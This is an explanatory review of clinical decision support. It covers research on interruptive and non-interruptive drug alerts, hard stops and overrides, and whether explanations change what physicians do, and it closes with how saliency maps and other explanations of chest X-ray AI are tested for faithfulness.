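If interruption is the main drawback of alerts, the obvious remedy is to offer the advice without interrupting. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, tested this with 12 clinicians at a New York hospital, seven of them physicians. Each worked on an invented patient with heart failure who was not taking a recommended drug. In one version, a box with the advice popped up when the clinician began ordering laboratory tests. In the other, the clinician could open the same box from a link in a sidebar. Everyone tried both versions, in random order.

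Many of the clinicians found the pop-up annoying because it interrupted what they were doing. They liked being able to deal with the sidebar version later, but seven of the 12 did not quickly notice its link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven already knew what the advice was because they had just used the pop-up version.

Participants did not always read the alerts they noticed, either. One clinician said of frequent pop-ups, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss". A first-year resident complained that the box contained too much text. Several people suggested a sidebar link that turns into a pop-up if nobody has opened it by the end of the day. The study tested twelve people in a laboratory, so it can't establish how often physicians miss a sidebar in real work, where they would have more practice with the screen but also more distractions.

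*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviews how often prescribers accept advice delivered in different forms. It counts advice as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription, either in the alert or afterwards. A promise to monitor the patient does not count. One study it cites found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of the cases where the prescriber had promised it, so some overrides that seem to follow the advice do not.

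On average, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from 15 pop-up systems and 62% of the advice from seven other systems. Four of the seven sent the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Two used fax or mail, and one left prescribers to start the check themselves. None used a flag beside the order, so the review can't show that a sidebar works better than a pop-up. It does suggest that prescribers accept more advice when a pharmacist has first removed the irrelevant warnings. The way researchers measure acceptance affects the rate about as much as the design does. In three studies that used both methods, counting later changes to the prescription as well as clicks in the alert raised acceptance from 18% to 47%, from 26% to 41% and from 40% to 66%.

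Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted an alert to interrupt only as much as the danger justified, and they accepted that a serious risk should stop them. They also cared about timing, because someone rushing through a series of orders will click past an alert that they might read in the afternoon while writing notes. They asked for flags instead of pop-ups, less urgent messages in batches, and a way to minimise an alert and return to it. The experience of the cancer clinics suggests that letting clinicians minimise alerts needs care, because an alert that keeps coming back can take as long to postpone as to answer.

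The 15 clinicians all worked at one Boston hospital, and most were residents. Only four of about 444 people answered an email, and the rest were recruited through personal recommendations, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The study also includes the staff who manage the alerts, and their account helps explain why there are so many pop-ups. Pop-ups are among the cheapest kinds of decision support to build, and the hospital retires no more than two a month from a pool of thousands.

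Many clinical alerts could probably be shown without interrupting physicians, and without much risk. An expert panel reviewed the 49 most frequent drug-interaction alerts at one academic medical centre and suggested that about two-thirds did not need to interrupt anyone, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*.

### The warfarin trial

The most forceful way to get a warning noticed is to block the order. A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

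Starting in August 2006, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a hard stop or to the existing practice. The hard stop displayed a message that the software could not process the order because of a significant interaction. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a type of pneumonia that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers called the alert "nearly hard" because clinicians could bypass it. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber and recommended stopping the combination.

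The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

The hard stop also delayed needed treatment for four patients, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic, in some cases for as long as three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but a patient who needs warfarin and doesn't get it can develop a dangerous clot. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had originally objected to the trial because it was so sure the hard stop would work that it thought it unethical to leave the control group without it.

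The gap of 44 percentage points between the groups means that the hard stop prevented about 85 more of the 194 orders, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many bleeds it prevented, but the researchers mainly measured orders. The gap may also overstate the hard stop's effect, because if a pharmacist phoned after more than ten minutes and the prescriber then cancelled the order, the cancellation would not be counted for the control group.

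Physicians who are sure of their decision can still override an alert that is hard to dismiss. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, Nasuhara and colleagues studied alerts for drug pairs that the official product information advises against. To override one, a physician had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed every day. Physicians still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, and the researchers found no injuries from those combinations in the patients' charts. The study counted 1,449 alerts but only 170 separate decisions, partly because some physicians clicked "cancel" to dismiss the warning, discovered that they had cancelled the order, and entered it again.

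Other physicians look for ways around interruptions. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a review of 32 articles on hard stops. Hard stops worked better than alerts that are easier to override in three of the four studies that compared them. But when one hospital made physicians enter the purpose of chemotherapy in a template, they avoided the template. At another, they rushed through a compulsory pain assessment and left contradictory records. None of the studies compared how many patients each type of alert harmed.

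Requiring a reason for an override is a milder barrier. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, analysed 162 randomised trials of decision support. The odds that a system improved care were 11 times higher if physicians had to give a reason for overriding it. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 64, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The researchers compared different systems in different trials, and the systems that required reasons may have had better advice. Hussain and colleagues found no sign that requiring a reason raised acceptance. Roshanov and colleagues warn that some physicians will accept bad advice to avoid the typing.

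### A message over an X-ray

None of these physicians was reading an image when the warning appeared. The closest comparison is an alert for anaesthetists, who watch a patient throughout an operation. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a coloured alert placed at the side of the screen, out of concern that a pop-up might appear in the middle of an emergency. Reading a chest X-ray also requires continuous visual attention, and a pop-up over the film would hide the image the physician needs to judge whether the message is right.

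If physicians treat AI messages like other alerts, they will spend about 2 to 8 seconds on an unrequested message, enough to read about 8 to 30 words. "Possible pneumothorax, top of right lung" is well within that limit. A 150-word chain of reasoning would take nearly 40 seconds to read, about five times the median for a drug-interaction alert, and most physicians would probably skip to the conclusion or close it. A hospital that measures reading time in the first weeks should expect it to fall later, as it did for the blood-pressure alert at Duke. Physicians who read images all day also face other interruptions, which make them even less likely to read a long message in full.

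A box drawn on the film interrupts less than a pop-up and is probably harder to miss than a sidebar link, because the physician is already looking at the lungs. Paragraphs in a panel beside the film are more like the New York sidebar, which more than half the clinicians overlooked. This suggests putting the finding and its location on the image and letting physicians open anything longer, though advice that people have to ask for has its own problems.

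Good timing could make an alert less disruptive. The English hospital networks tell staff to look at the AI's result after making their own assessment. Alert research gives another reason for this order, since a message that arrives then doesn't interrupt their search of the film. The message shouldn't arrive much later, though, because a warning about a collapsed lung is of little use once the emergency physician has sent the patient home. By the Boston clinicians' standard, a suspected large pneumothorax on a film that nobody has opened would justify a pop-up, but an old rib fracture would not.

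A hard stop on an X-ray might keep a physician from closing the film without accepting each mark or explaining why it is wrong. This would be riskier than the hard stop in Philadelphia, because an AI may mark a finding that isn't there, whereas the warfarin alert was always right that the patient's orders contained both drugs. In the earlier example of 1,000 films, 49 of the software's 67 pneumothorax flags were false. If physicians accepted false flags at the rates at which the two Philadelphia groups gave up their orders, they would accept about 7 of the 49 without a hard stop and 28 with one. Physicians who can see the film should do better, but a junior doctor who is unsure what a mark shows may find it easier to accept it than to explain why it is wrong.

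## Whether giving reasons changes what physicians do

Physicians have told researchers for more than forty years that they want medical software to explain its advice. When researchers added reasons to the advice and measured what physicians did, the reasons usually changed little. It mattered more whether the advice appeared automatically or physicians had to look it up. A few kinds of detail may help, but the evidence is limited.

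### A program that answered "why"

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. Each of its rules treated certain findings as evidence for a certain conclusion. To identify the bacterium causing an infection, MYCIN went through the relevant rules and asked the physician for any facts it lacked.

Physicians using MYCIN could type WHY whenever the program asked them a question. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes a sample session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply. It lists what it has already established about the organism, including its shape and how it reacts to a laboratory stain. Then it shows that if the patient caught the infection elsewhere, there is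 strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria.

Typing WHY again shows why the program needs the family. Typing HOW and the number of a listed fact shows the rule that established it. For the stain, which the physician had entered, MYCIN prints only "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

MYCIN explained its reasoning only when the physician asked, and only one step at a time. Its explanations were faithful, because it translated into English the rule it was actually running, but they didn't justify the rule. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later account by MYCIN's developers, the program had no knowledge of the mechanisms that made a rule's conclusion follow from its conditions. A physician could learn that a hospital infection pointed to different bacteria but not why, which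 left students without a reason that specialists could supply from memory.

No hospital ever used MYCIN in routine care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its developers explain that they didn't try it in a clinic because they expected physicians to reject it, however good its advice and explanations were. A consultation could take from 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy, and physicians would have spent part of it typing in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The developers' next program, ONCOCIN, helped with cancer chemotherapy. It took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that physicians had been filling in by hand, and a Stanford clinic began using it in 1981.

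### What physicians say they want

The MYCIN team believed that physicians would accept programs like MYCIN only if the programs could explain their decisions, and in 1980 they surveyed physicians to find out. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), 146 physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). A program's ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45.

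The physicians were not asked to choose between reasons and accuracy, so their answers don't show that they care more about reasons. They probably rejected perfection because they considered it unrealistic. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians will accept a program that performs as well as a human expert, provided it can also explain its advice.

More surprisingly, the physicians ranked "should demand little effort to learn or use" ninth, at 0.35, although effort was a main reason the developers kept MYCIN out of the clinic. Nearly half of the respondents had no experience with computers, so they had little basis for guessing how much the effort would bother them. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford-affiliated physicians who received the questionnaire by mail.

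Physicians' top requirement was a program "able to explain" its decisions. MYCIN's commands, which let users ask for an explanation, fit that wording well. A physician who wants that may still dislike a paragraph of reasons that appears with every result.

More recent interviews show what physicians want from an alert. Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, showed eight doctors and 12 pharmacists pictures of the 20 most frequent interaction alerts at an Australian teaching hospital. Many found the alerts hard to read, and one hospital doctor complained of "far too much text". Many also thought the alerts did not clearly explain how the two drugs interact or how serious the danger is.

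These complaints are compatible. The doctor who objected to the amount of text also wanted the alerts to list which heart tracings and blood tests to repeat. People were annoyed by generic text, such as the same statement about a whole class of drugs in alert after alert. They wanted a short summary at the top, the patient's own history and test results, the likelihood of harm and the name of a safer drug. One pharmacist said the label "major" should specify "major for who? For how many people?"

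But the interviews lasted about an hour, which allowed around three minutes for each alert. Clinicians at work usually close an alert within seconds, so they may not use the information they would like to study when given three minutes.

### Explanations in an unhurried experiment

Explanations can improve decisions when people have time for them. Suermondt and Cooper, in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, tested this in the early 1990s with ALARM, a program that interprets monitor readings during an operation. ALARM used a belief network, a diagram of 37 linked variables, to calculate the probability of several emergencies. A second program, INSITE, could show which readings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it, and through which links each reading affected it.

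Six trainee anaesthetists and seven medical students each diagnosed ten written cases, first on their own and then after consulting ALARM, with explanations from INSITE available for half of the cases. Participants added a new wrong diagnosis in seven of the 65 assessments without explanations and in one of the 65 with them. In 31 assessments with explanations and 19 without, an anaesthetist judged that the participant planned to act more confidently after consulting ALARM.

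The explanations seem to have improved the physicians' diagnoses without raising their opinion of the program. They rated its advice better than "somewhat helpful" in 31 assessments with explanations and 35 without. They may even have become more critical, judging that ALARM's model missed the essence of the case in 24 assessments with explanations and 14 without, though chance could account for that difference (p = 0.10).

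The statistical tests treated the 130 assessments as independent although they came from only 13 people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. ALARM also ranked the right diagnosis as most probable in all ten cases, because the researchers did not want to mislead anyone. Greater confidence was therefore a good thing. The experiment can't show whether explanations would help a physician catch a wrong diagnosis or make it more convincing, a question that later experiments with AI have examined.

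The participants could also explore each case for as long as they liked. Suermondt and Cooper wondered whether clinicians would bother with explanations that took up their time.

### The potassium trial

A large trial in outpatient clinics tested one feature the Australian interviewees later asked for. Over six months, researchers randomly assigned 1,029 physicians to receive one of two versions of an alert about drug pairs that can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level. One version was the standard alert, and the other also displayed the patient's latest potassium and creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

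The added results should have mattered most for patients whose potassium was already high or whose kidneys were working poorly. For those patients, physicians followed 15.3% of the alerts that showed the results and 16.8% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% of the alerts with results and 18.6% of those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

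The fall in adherence among normal-risk patients may have been appropriate, since a normal potassium level is a sound reason to override the alert. But physicians who read the numbers should also have followed the alert more often when potassium was high. Instead, those who saw the results followed it about equally often in both groups of patients (15.3% and 14.6%). The extra numbers may have just made the alert longer and easier to dismiss. The adherence rates fit both explanations because they don't show whether an override was right.

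Physicians also had to interpret the numbers themselves. When an alert displays a potassium of 5.3, the physician must remember that this is high and work out what it means for the order. Software can do that step. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (2021), Chou, Boyce and colleagues developed interaction rules that use the patient's record to help decide whether an alert is relevant before anyone sees it.

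### Two reviews that disagree

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) analysed 70 randomised trials to find what successful decision support has in common. The systems improved care in 68% of the trials. Of the 15 features examined, four independently predicted success: providing advice automatically, recommending an action, giving the advice when and where the physician decides, and using a computer. Giving the reasoning behind the advice and giving the research evidence for it were also among the 15, but neither independently predicted success.

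Systems that recommended an action had a success rate 35 percentage points higher than systems that gave only an assessment. An assessment might state that a patient is at high risk of heart disease, and a recommendation would add that the physician should start a beta blocker.

Kawamoto and colleagues also looked at trials that compared different versions of a system. Physicians' responses changed little when researchers worded the advice more strongly, made it more specific, backed it with data from the physicians' own hospital or added citations to the literature.

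The review's most striking result is that decision support succeeded in 75% of cases when physicians received it automatically and in none when they had to seek it out. The second figure is probably based on very few systems. According to Roshanov and colleagues, the review's data contained 71 comparisons, 23 of which were failures. If the 48 successes were 75% of the automatic systems, there were 64 automatic systems and only seven that physicians had to consult. Even if 30% of systems that physicians must consult worked, seven in a row would fail about 8% of the time.

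The later review, by Roshanov and colleagues, covers 162 trials, in which 58% of the systems succeeded. Its results match the earlier ones on only one of the four features in the table.

| Feature of the system | Kawamoto and colleagues, trials to 2003 | Roshanov and colleagues, trials to January 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician must give a reason for overriding | Success rate 41 points higher | Odds of success 11.23 times as high (1.98 to 63.72) |
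| Advice appears inside the charting or ordering software | 37 points higher | Odds 0.37 times as high (0.17 to 0.80) |
| Advice is automatic | 75 points higher | No clear link |
| Advice arrives when and where the physician decides | 48 points higher, borderline | No clear link |

If half of the systems without a feature succeeded, an odds ratio of 11.23 would mean that 92% of the systems with it succeeded, with a confidence interval of 66% to 98%. Under the same assumption, the odds ratio of 0.37 for advice inside the charting software would mean a success rate of 27%, with an interval of 15% to 44%.

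Two reviews of overlapping evidence reached opposite conclusions about charting software. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that the reason is alert fatigue, in which a hospital that can put advice into its records system tends to add more and more, and any single message loses its effect among the others. This is plausible and fits the evidence that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they get more per visit, but their review did not measure how many other alerts the physicians were receiving.

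The two reviews also covered different trials. Kawamoto and colleagues included systems that did not use a computer, while Roshanov and colleagues excluded them and added several more years of trials. A stand-alone system in the earlier review could therefore be quite different from a stand-alone program in the later one.

Testing too many features on too little data may explain much of the rest, because it produces chance findings and exaggerates real ones. Roshanov and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that an analysis needs about ten failed systems for every feature it tests. Kawamoto and colleagues had 23 failures, enough for two features, but tested 15. Roshanov and colleagues calculate that testing 15 would have required 460 trials. The later review tested six main features on 68 failures, which is better, but the confidence interval around 11.23 is still very wide.

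Both reviews also share a weakness that more data wouldn't remove. Each trial randomly assigned physicians to have decision support or not, but didn't randomly assign the system's features. A feature such as the required reason may therefore seem to cause an improvement that came from better advice or a better design team. Roshanov and colleagues call their analysis observational, even though it draws on randomised trials. They also found that systems were more likely to succeed in trials run by the systems' own developers (odds ratio 4.35).

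Both reviews counted a system as a success or a failure largely on whether its benefit was statistically significant, so a trivial improvement in a huge trial can count as a success and a useful one in a small trial as a failure. Roshanov and colleagues also excluded software that analyses images, which leaves a further gap for chest X-rays.

Kawamoto later co-wrote *The perils of meta-regression to identify clinical decision support system success factors* (2015), which warns that this kind of analysis can produce misleading conclusions. *The road to effective clinical decision support*, an editorial published with the 2013 review, calls evidence on what makes decision support effective "sorely lacking".

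### Changing one feature at a time

A better test gives two groups of physicians systems that differ in only one feature. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 such trials. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, physicians followed recommended practice with the feature than without it, with the number of trials in brackets. The review separates trials that adjusted for initial differences between the groups from those that could not.

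| Feature added | Adjusted for starting differences | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Advice appears automatically instead of on request | No trials | +22.2 (3) |
| Advice uses more of the patient's data | +6.2 (1) | +3.0 (3) |
| Advice has more evidence behind it | No trials | +5.0 (2) |
| Physician must respond to the advice | +0.1 (1) | −2.0 (3) |
| Advice includes a recommendation | −0.4 (1) | +1.0 (1) |
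| Patient's data displayed with the advice | No trials | −4.0 (1) |

Decision support as a whole has a small effect, so a feature that adds six points is worth having. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites an analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients getting the desired care by 5.8%.

Automatic delivery has by far the largest effect, which supports Kawamoto and colleagues, but the evidence, from three trials, is low-certainty. Physicians may not know they need advice until they see it. The New York clinicians who overlooked a sidebar link had the same problem on a smaller scale.

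The four-point loss from displaying the patient's data probably comes from the potassium trial, where the gap between 14.6% and 18.6% is also exactly four points. It is therefore probably not a second failure of the idea behind that trial.

The trials that required a response found almost no benefit, whereas both older reviews had linked required reasons to success. These findings don't directly conflict, because a required response may be a single click rather than a reason, and Van de Velde and colleagues excluded systems whose advice physicians had to follow. But if the advantage in the older reviews came mostly from better warnings, it would also shrink when researchers held the system constant.

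The reasons physicians enter also suggest that requiring a reason doesn't always make them think. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%) as recommended. Some surely did, but the review by Hussain and colleagues showed that there is often no record of the promised monitoring, so choosing a reason from a menu may be little more than another way to close the alert.

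The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from the printed reminders that clinics often attached to patients' charts before screens were common in consulting rooms. *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals* (2017) analysed 34 studies and found a median improvement of 6.8 points in patients' care. An earlier version of that review found a median improvement of 12.0 points for reminders that explained their content or advice and 4.2 points for those that didn't. Reminders with space for a written reply also did better than those without (13.7 points against 4.3).

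The update again found better results with explanations and with space for a reply, and also with references to an influential source (summarized by McAvoy, 2018, in *569 Computer-generated reminders on paper benefit quality of care*). The finding on references partly contradicts Kawamoto and colleagues, who found that citations added little.

These are again comparisons between trials, so the reminders with explanations may have been better in other ways. Paper also suits explanations better than a pop-up does, because a printed sheet on the chart doesn't stop anyone from entering an order, and the physician can read it while the patient is undressing. Half the studies concerned preventive care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, where a sentence about why the patient is due may be all the physician needs to raise the subject. A review of 28 trials of on-screen reminders found no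 feature that clearly predicted a larger effect, although one institution with its own well-developed software did much better than the rest.

### Which details helped

The best evidence supports software that uses information about the patient to shape its advice. Van de Velde and colleagues rate that evidence as moderately certain, and this is the only feature for which they also found a modest improvement in patients' health. The potassium trial instead printed patient data for the physician to interpret. Chest X-ray software tailors its advice if it takes account of a fever or last year's film when deciding whether to flag a shadow. Listing the fever and the old film beside the flag would be closer to the potassium trial, as would showing a score such as 0.87, which the physician also has to interpret.

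The evidence for including a recommended action in an alert is weaker. "Possible pneumothorax" is an assessment, and adding "consider a CT scan" would make it a recommendation. Alerts with recommendations did well in comparisons between trials, but adding a recommendation made no difference in the two trials that tested it directly. Still, it takes only a few words, and prescribers ask for it. It is more useful to an emergency physician than to a radiologist, who may not be treating the patient.

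Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to explain why a message has appeared. One sentence of reasons seems to have helped in paper reminders, and INSITE's fuller explanations helped people who had time to explore them. Citations, stronger wording and unprocessed test results have the least support, though the paper reminders provide some evidence for citations.

The failure of on-request advice doesn't show that reasons must appear automatically, because the systems that failed made physicians look for the advice itself. A physician who never opens a sidebar about a collapsed lung misses the collapsed lung. If the finding is already on display and only the reasons have to be opened, a physician who skips them loses only what they would have added.

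The Australian interviewees also asked how likely a patient is to come to harm, which was not among the 15 features that Kawamoto and colleagues checked. For a flagged film, the equivalent is how often such a flag is right. A department could calculate this from its own films and show it in one line, such as "about one in four films with this flag shows a pneumothorax".

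## What an AI explanation of a chest X-ray is, and whether it is true of the model

MYCIN could print the rule it was running. Most software that reads chest X-rays is instead a neural network, which turns the pixels of an image into a score using millions of numbers set during training, none of which means anything to a physician. Explaining the score therefore requires an extra calculation or piece of text, which may not match what the network did.

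A physician can often tell from the film whether an explanation makes medical sense, but not whether it is true of the model. To test that, researchers have to change the film and see what happens to the model's output. In such tests, many explanations prove only loosely connected to the output.

### What each kind claims

Five kinds of explanation can accompany a finding. Each makes a different claim, and so can be wrong in a different way.

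| Kind | Claim | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | The finding is this likely | Films with that score have the finding much more or less often |
| Box | The finding is inside this area | The finding is elsewhere or absent |
| Saliency map | These areas most influenced the output | Hiding them hardly changes the output |
| Similar past case | This film resembles an old one with a known diagnosis | The model matched the films on something irrelevant, such as the X-ray machine |
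| Written rationale | The film has these features, and they led to the result | The features are absent, or the result doesn't depend on them |

A box shows where the model locates disease, while a saliency map shows which parts of the image influenced the model's output. The two look alike on the screen, and a physician who sees a red patch over the right lung will probably take it to mean that the disease is there. But the model may have reacted to a pacemaker wire or to the letters in the corner of the film, and an accurate map would then highlight those.

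A confidence score explains little because it gives no reason for the result, and its meaning can change from one hospital to the next. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and chose a cut-off score for each finding there. The network caught 42.4% of the films with fluid in the lung tissue (oedema) at the NIH but only about one of 121 at Stanford. It still ranked most Stanford films with oedema above those without it, but the NIH cut-off no longer worked there.

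### One film or the whole system

All five explanations in the table are local, meaning each concerns one result for one patient. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, such as what kind of films its developers trained it on, which features it usually relies on, or which findings it tends to miss. Most explanation methods for medical images are local and are applied after the network is trained, according to *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* (Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues, 2024).

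Many local explanations can together form a global one. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses. It reached 82% accuracy on new pictures, and saliency maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

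A developer can find a fault like this by going through hundreds of maps, but a physician sees one map at a time, while deciding about a patient, and is unlikely to notice the pattern. Information about the model as a whole, such as how often its flags are right at this hospital, may be more useful to the physician.

### How Grad-CAM makes its map

Selvaraju and colleagues made those maps with Grad-CAM, which has become one of the most common saliency methods for chest X-rays. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one picture for one finding, in four steps:

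1. For every cell of every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much the finding's score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map to get one weight for that map.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results together, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.

In symbols, with y for the score, Aₖ for feature map number k, and Z for the number of cells in it:

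αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The first line gives the weight αₖ and the second gives the saliency map L. Software then enlarges L to the size of the film and colours it.

Suppose a network scores an X-ray for pneumothorax using only two feature maps of four cells each. The gradients for the first map are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, and those for the second are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2. The first pattern therefore counts towards a pneumothorax and the second against it.

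| Part of the film | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.3 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The physician would see a bright patch at the top left and almost nothing elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those areas probably belong to some other category, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. But the map then omits the evidence against a pneumothorax in the lower half of this film, which nearly cancelled the evidence for one.

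The colours can also mislead because software usually scales them to the brightest cell, so a peak of 0.12 can look as red as a peak of 1.2. The map is coarser than it looks. The convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained has a final grid of 10 by 10 cells, so on a film 40 cm wide each cell covers about 4 cm, which is wider than a lung nodule.

In that network, and many others, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a feature map, and the Grad-CAM totals, before negative values are set to zero, add up to the score apart from a constant. In the example they add up to 0.3. The map therefore divides the score among areas of the film, so a bright map gives a physician no independent evidence for a high score.

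### Plausible, faithful and correct

An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a radiologist, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. A finding is correct if the patient has it. These properties are easy to confuse because a good system would have all of them.

Suppose a classifier has learned from its training X-rays that patients with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, usually have a pneumothorax. It responds to the drain and hardly at all to the lung. It flags a pneumothorax in three patients with drains and produces a saliency map for each.

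| Patient | Pneumothorax? | The map highlights | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No, the lung has healed | The top of the lung, where trapped air often collects | Plausible only |
| B | No, the lung has healed | The drain | Faithful only |
| C | Yes | The opposite shoulder | Correct only |

Patient B's map is the most useful of the three because it looks absurd, so the physician can see that the reason is bad and ignore the flag. Patient A's map looks excellent and might lead the physician to leave the drain in unnecessarily. Patient C's physician might dismiss a correct flag because the map is bad.

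Each property needs its own test. Researchers check whether a finding is correct by comparing it with a CT scan or the judgment of a panel of radiologists. They check whether an explanation is plausible by asking clinicians or comparing it with radiologists' outlines. Ihongbe and colleagues, for example, asked medical professionals to compare two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and LIME, and the participants found Grad-CAM more coherent and trusted it more. These ratings don't measure which method is more faithful to the model. To test that, researchers have to hide or change part of the image and see whether the model's output changes.

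Selvaraju and colleagues ran such a test on 2,510 everyday photographs. They covered patches of each photograph, measured how much the score changed, and compared the results with the maps. Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the test results, where 1 means the map ordered the patches exactly as the test did and 0 means no relation. Older methods had correlations of 0.168 to 0.220, so Grad-CAM was the most faithful method available, but the match was still weak.

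### Where the maps point on chest films

Chapagai and colleagues published the largest recent test of saliency maps on chest films in November 2026. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which processes the film as a set of small squares, on the NIH films. They tested both on 25,554 films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on the Stanford films, and other radiologists had marked the most representative point of each. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of the findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' points.

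Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts on the NIH films and 5.3% of thickened lung linings on the Hanoi films. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map that tends to light up the middle of the film would often hit it. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares each box with copies of it moved elsewhere on the film, and does the same for the radiologists' boxes. The part of the score that a moved copy also gets is not evidence that the method found the disease.

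These hit rates measure whether the maps are plausible. A miss can mean that the map misrepresents the network, or that it correctly shows the network using something outside the outline. Chapagai and colleagues also checked that the maps depend on what the networks learned. When they replaced the trained values in the last part of each network with random ones, the new maps no longer resembled the old ones. This is a minimum requirement, and a map that meets it can still be unfaithful in detail.

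For the transformer, the map itself is probably at fault much of the time. Its Grad-CAM maps barely agreed with two other saliency methods, LIME and SHAP, on how concentrated the highlighting was on the chest, while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other. Grad-CAM was not designed for transformers and doesn't transfer well to them, but it still produces a colourful picture.

### Whether a map gives away a wrong flag

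The usual argument for showing a saliency map is that one that often misses the outline could still be useful if it looks odd when the network is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of each map that lay on the lungs and heart with the share of the film those organs occupy. The test included many errors, because between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were false, depending on the network and the hospital.

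The maps did not separate the true flags from the false ones. For the convolutional network on the NIH films, when one true and one false flag were picked at random, the map's concentration on the chest ranked the true flag higher 48% of the time, against 50% by chance. The network's confidence, measured as how far the score was from the cut-off, ranked the true flag higher 65% of the time.

Adding the maps to a detector that already used the model's confidence never helped by more than about one percentage point on this scale, even at the optimistic end of the confidence intervals. In Hanoi, adding them made the convolutional network's detector about two points worse. A map concentrated on the chest was a slight sign of error on the NIH films but a sign that the flag was right in Hanoi, so a rule learned at one hospital was backwards at the other.

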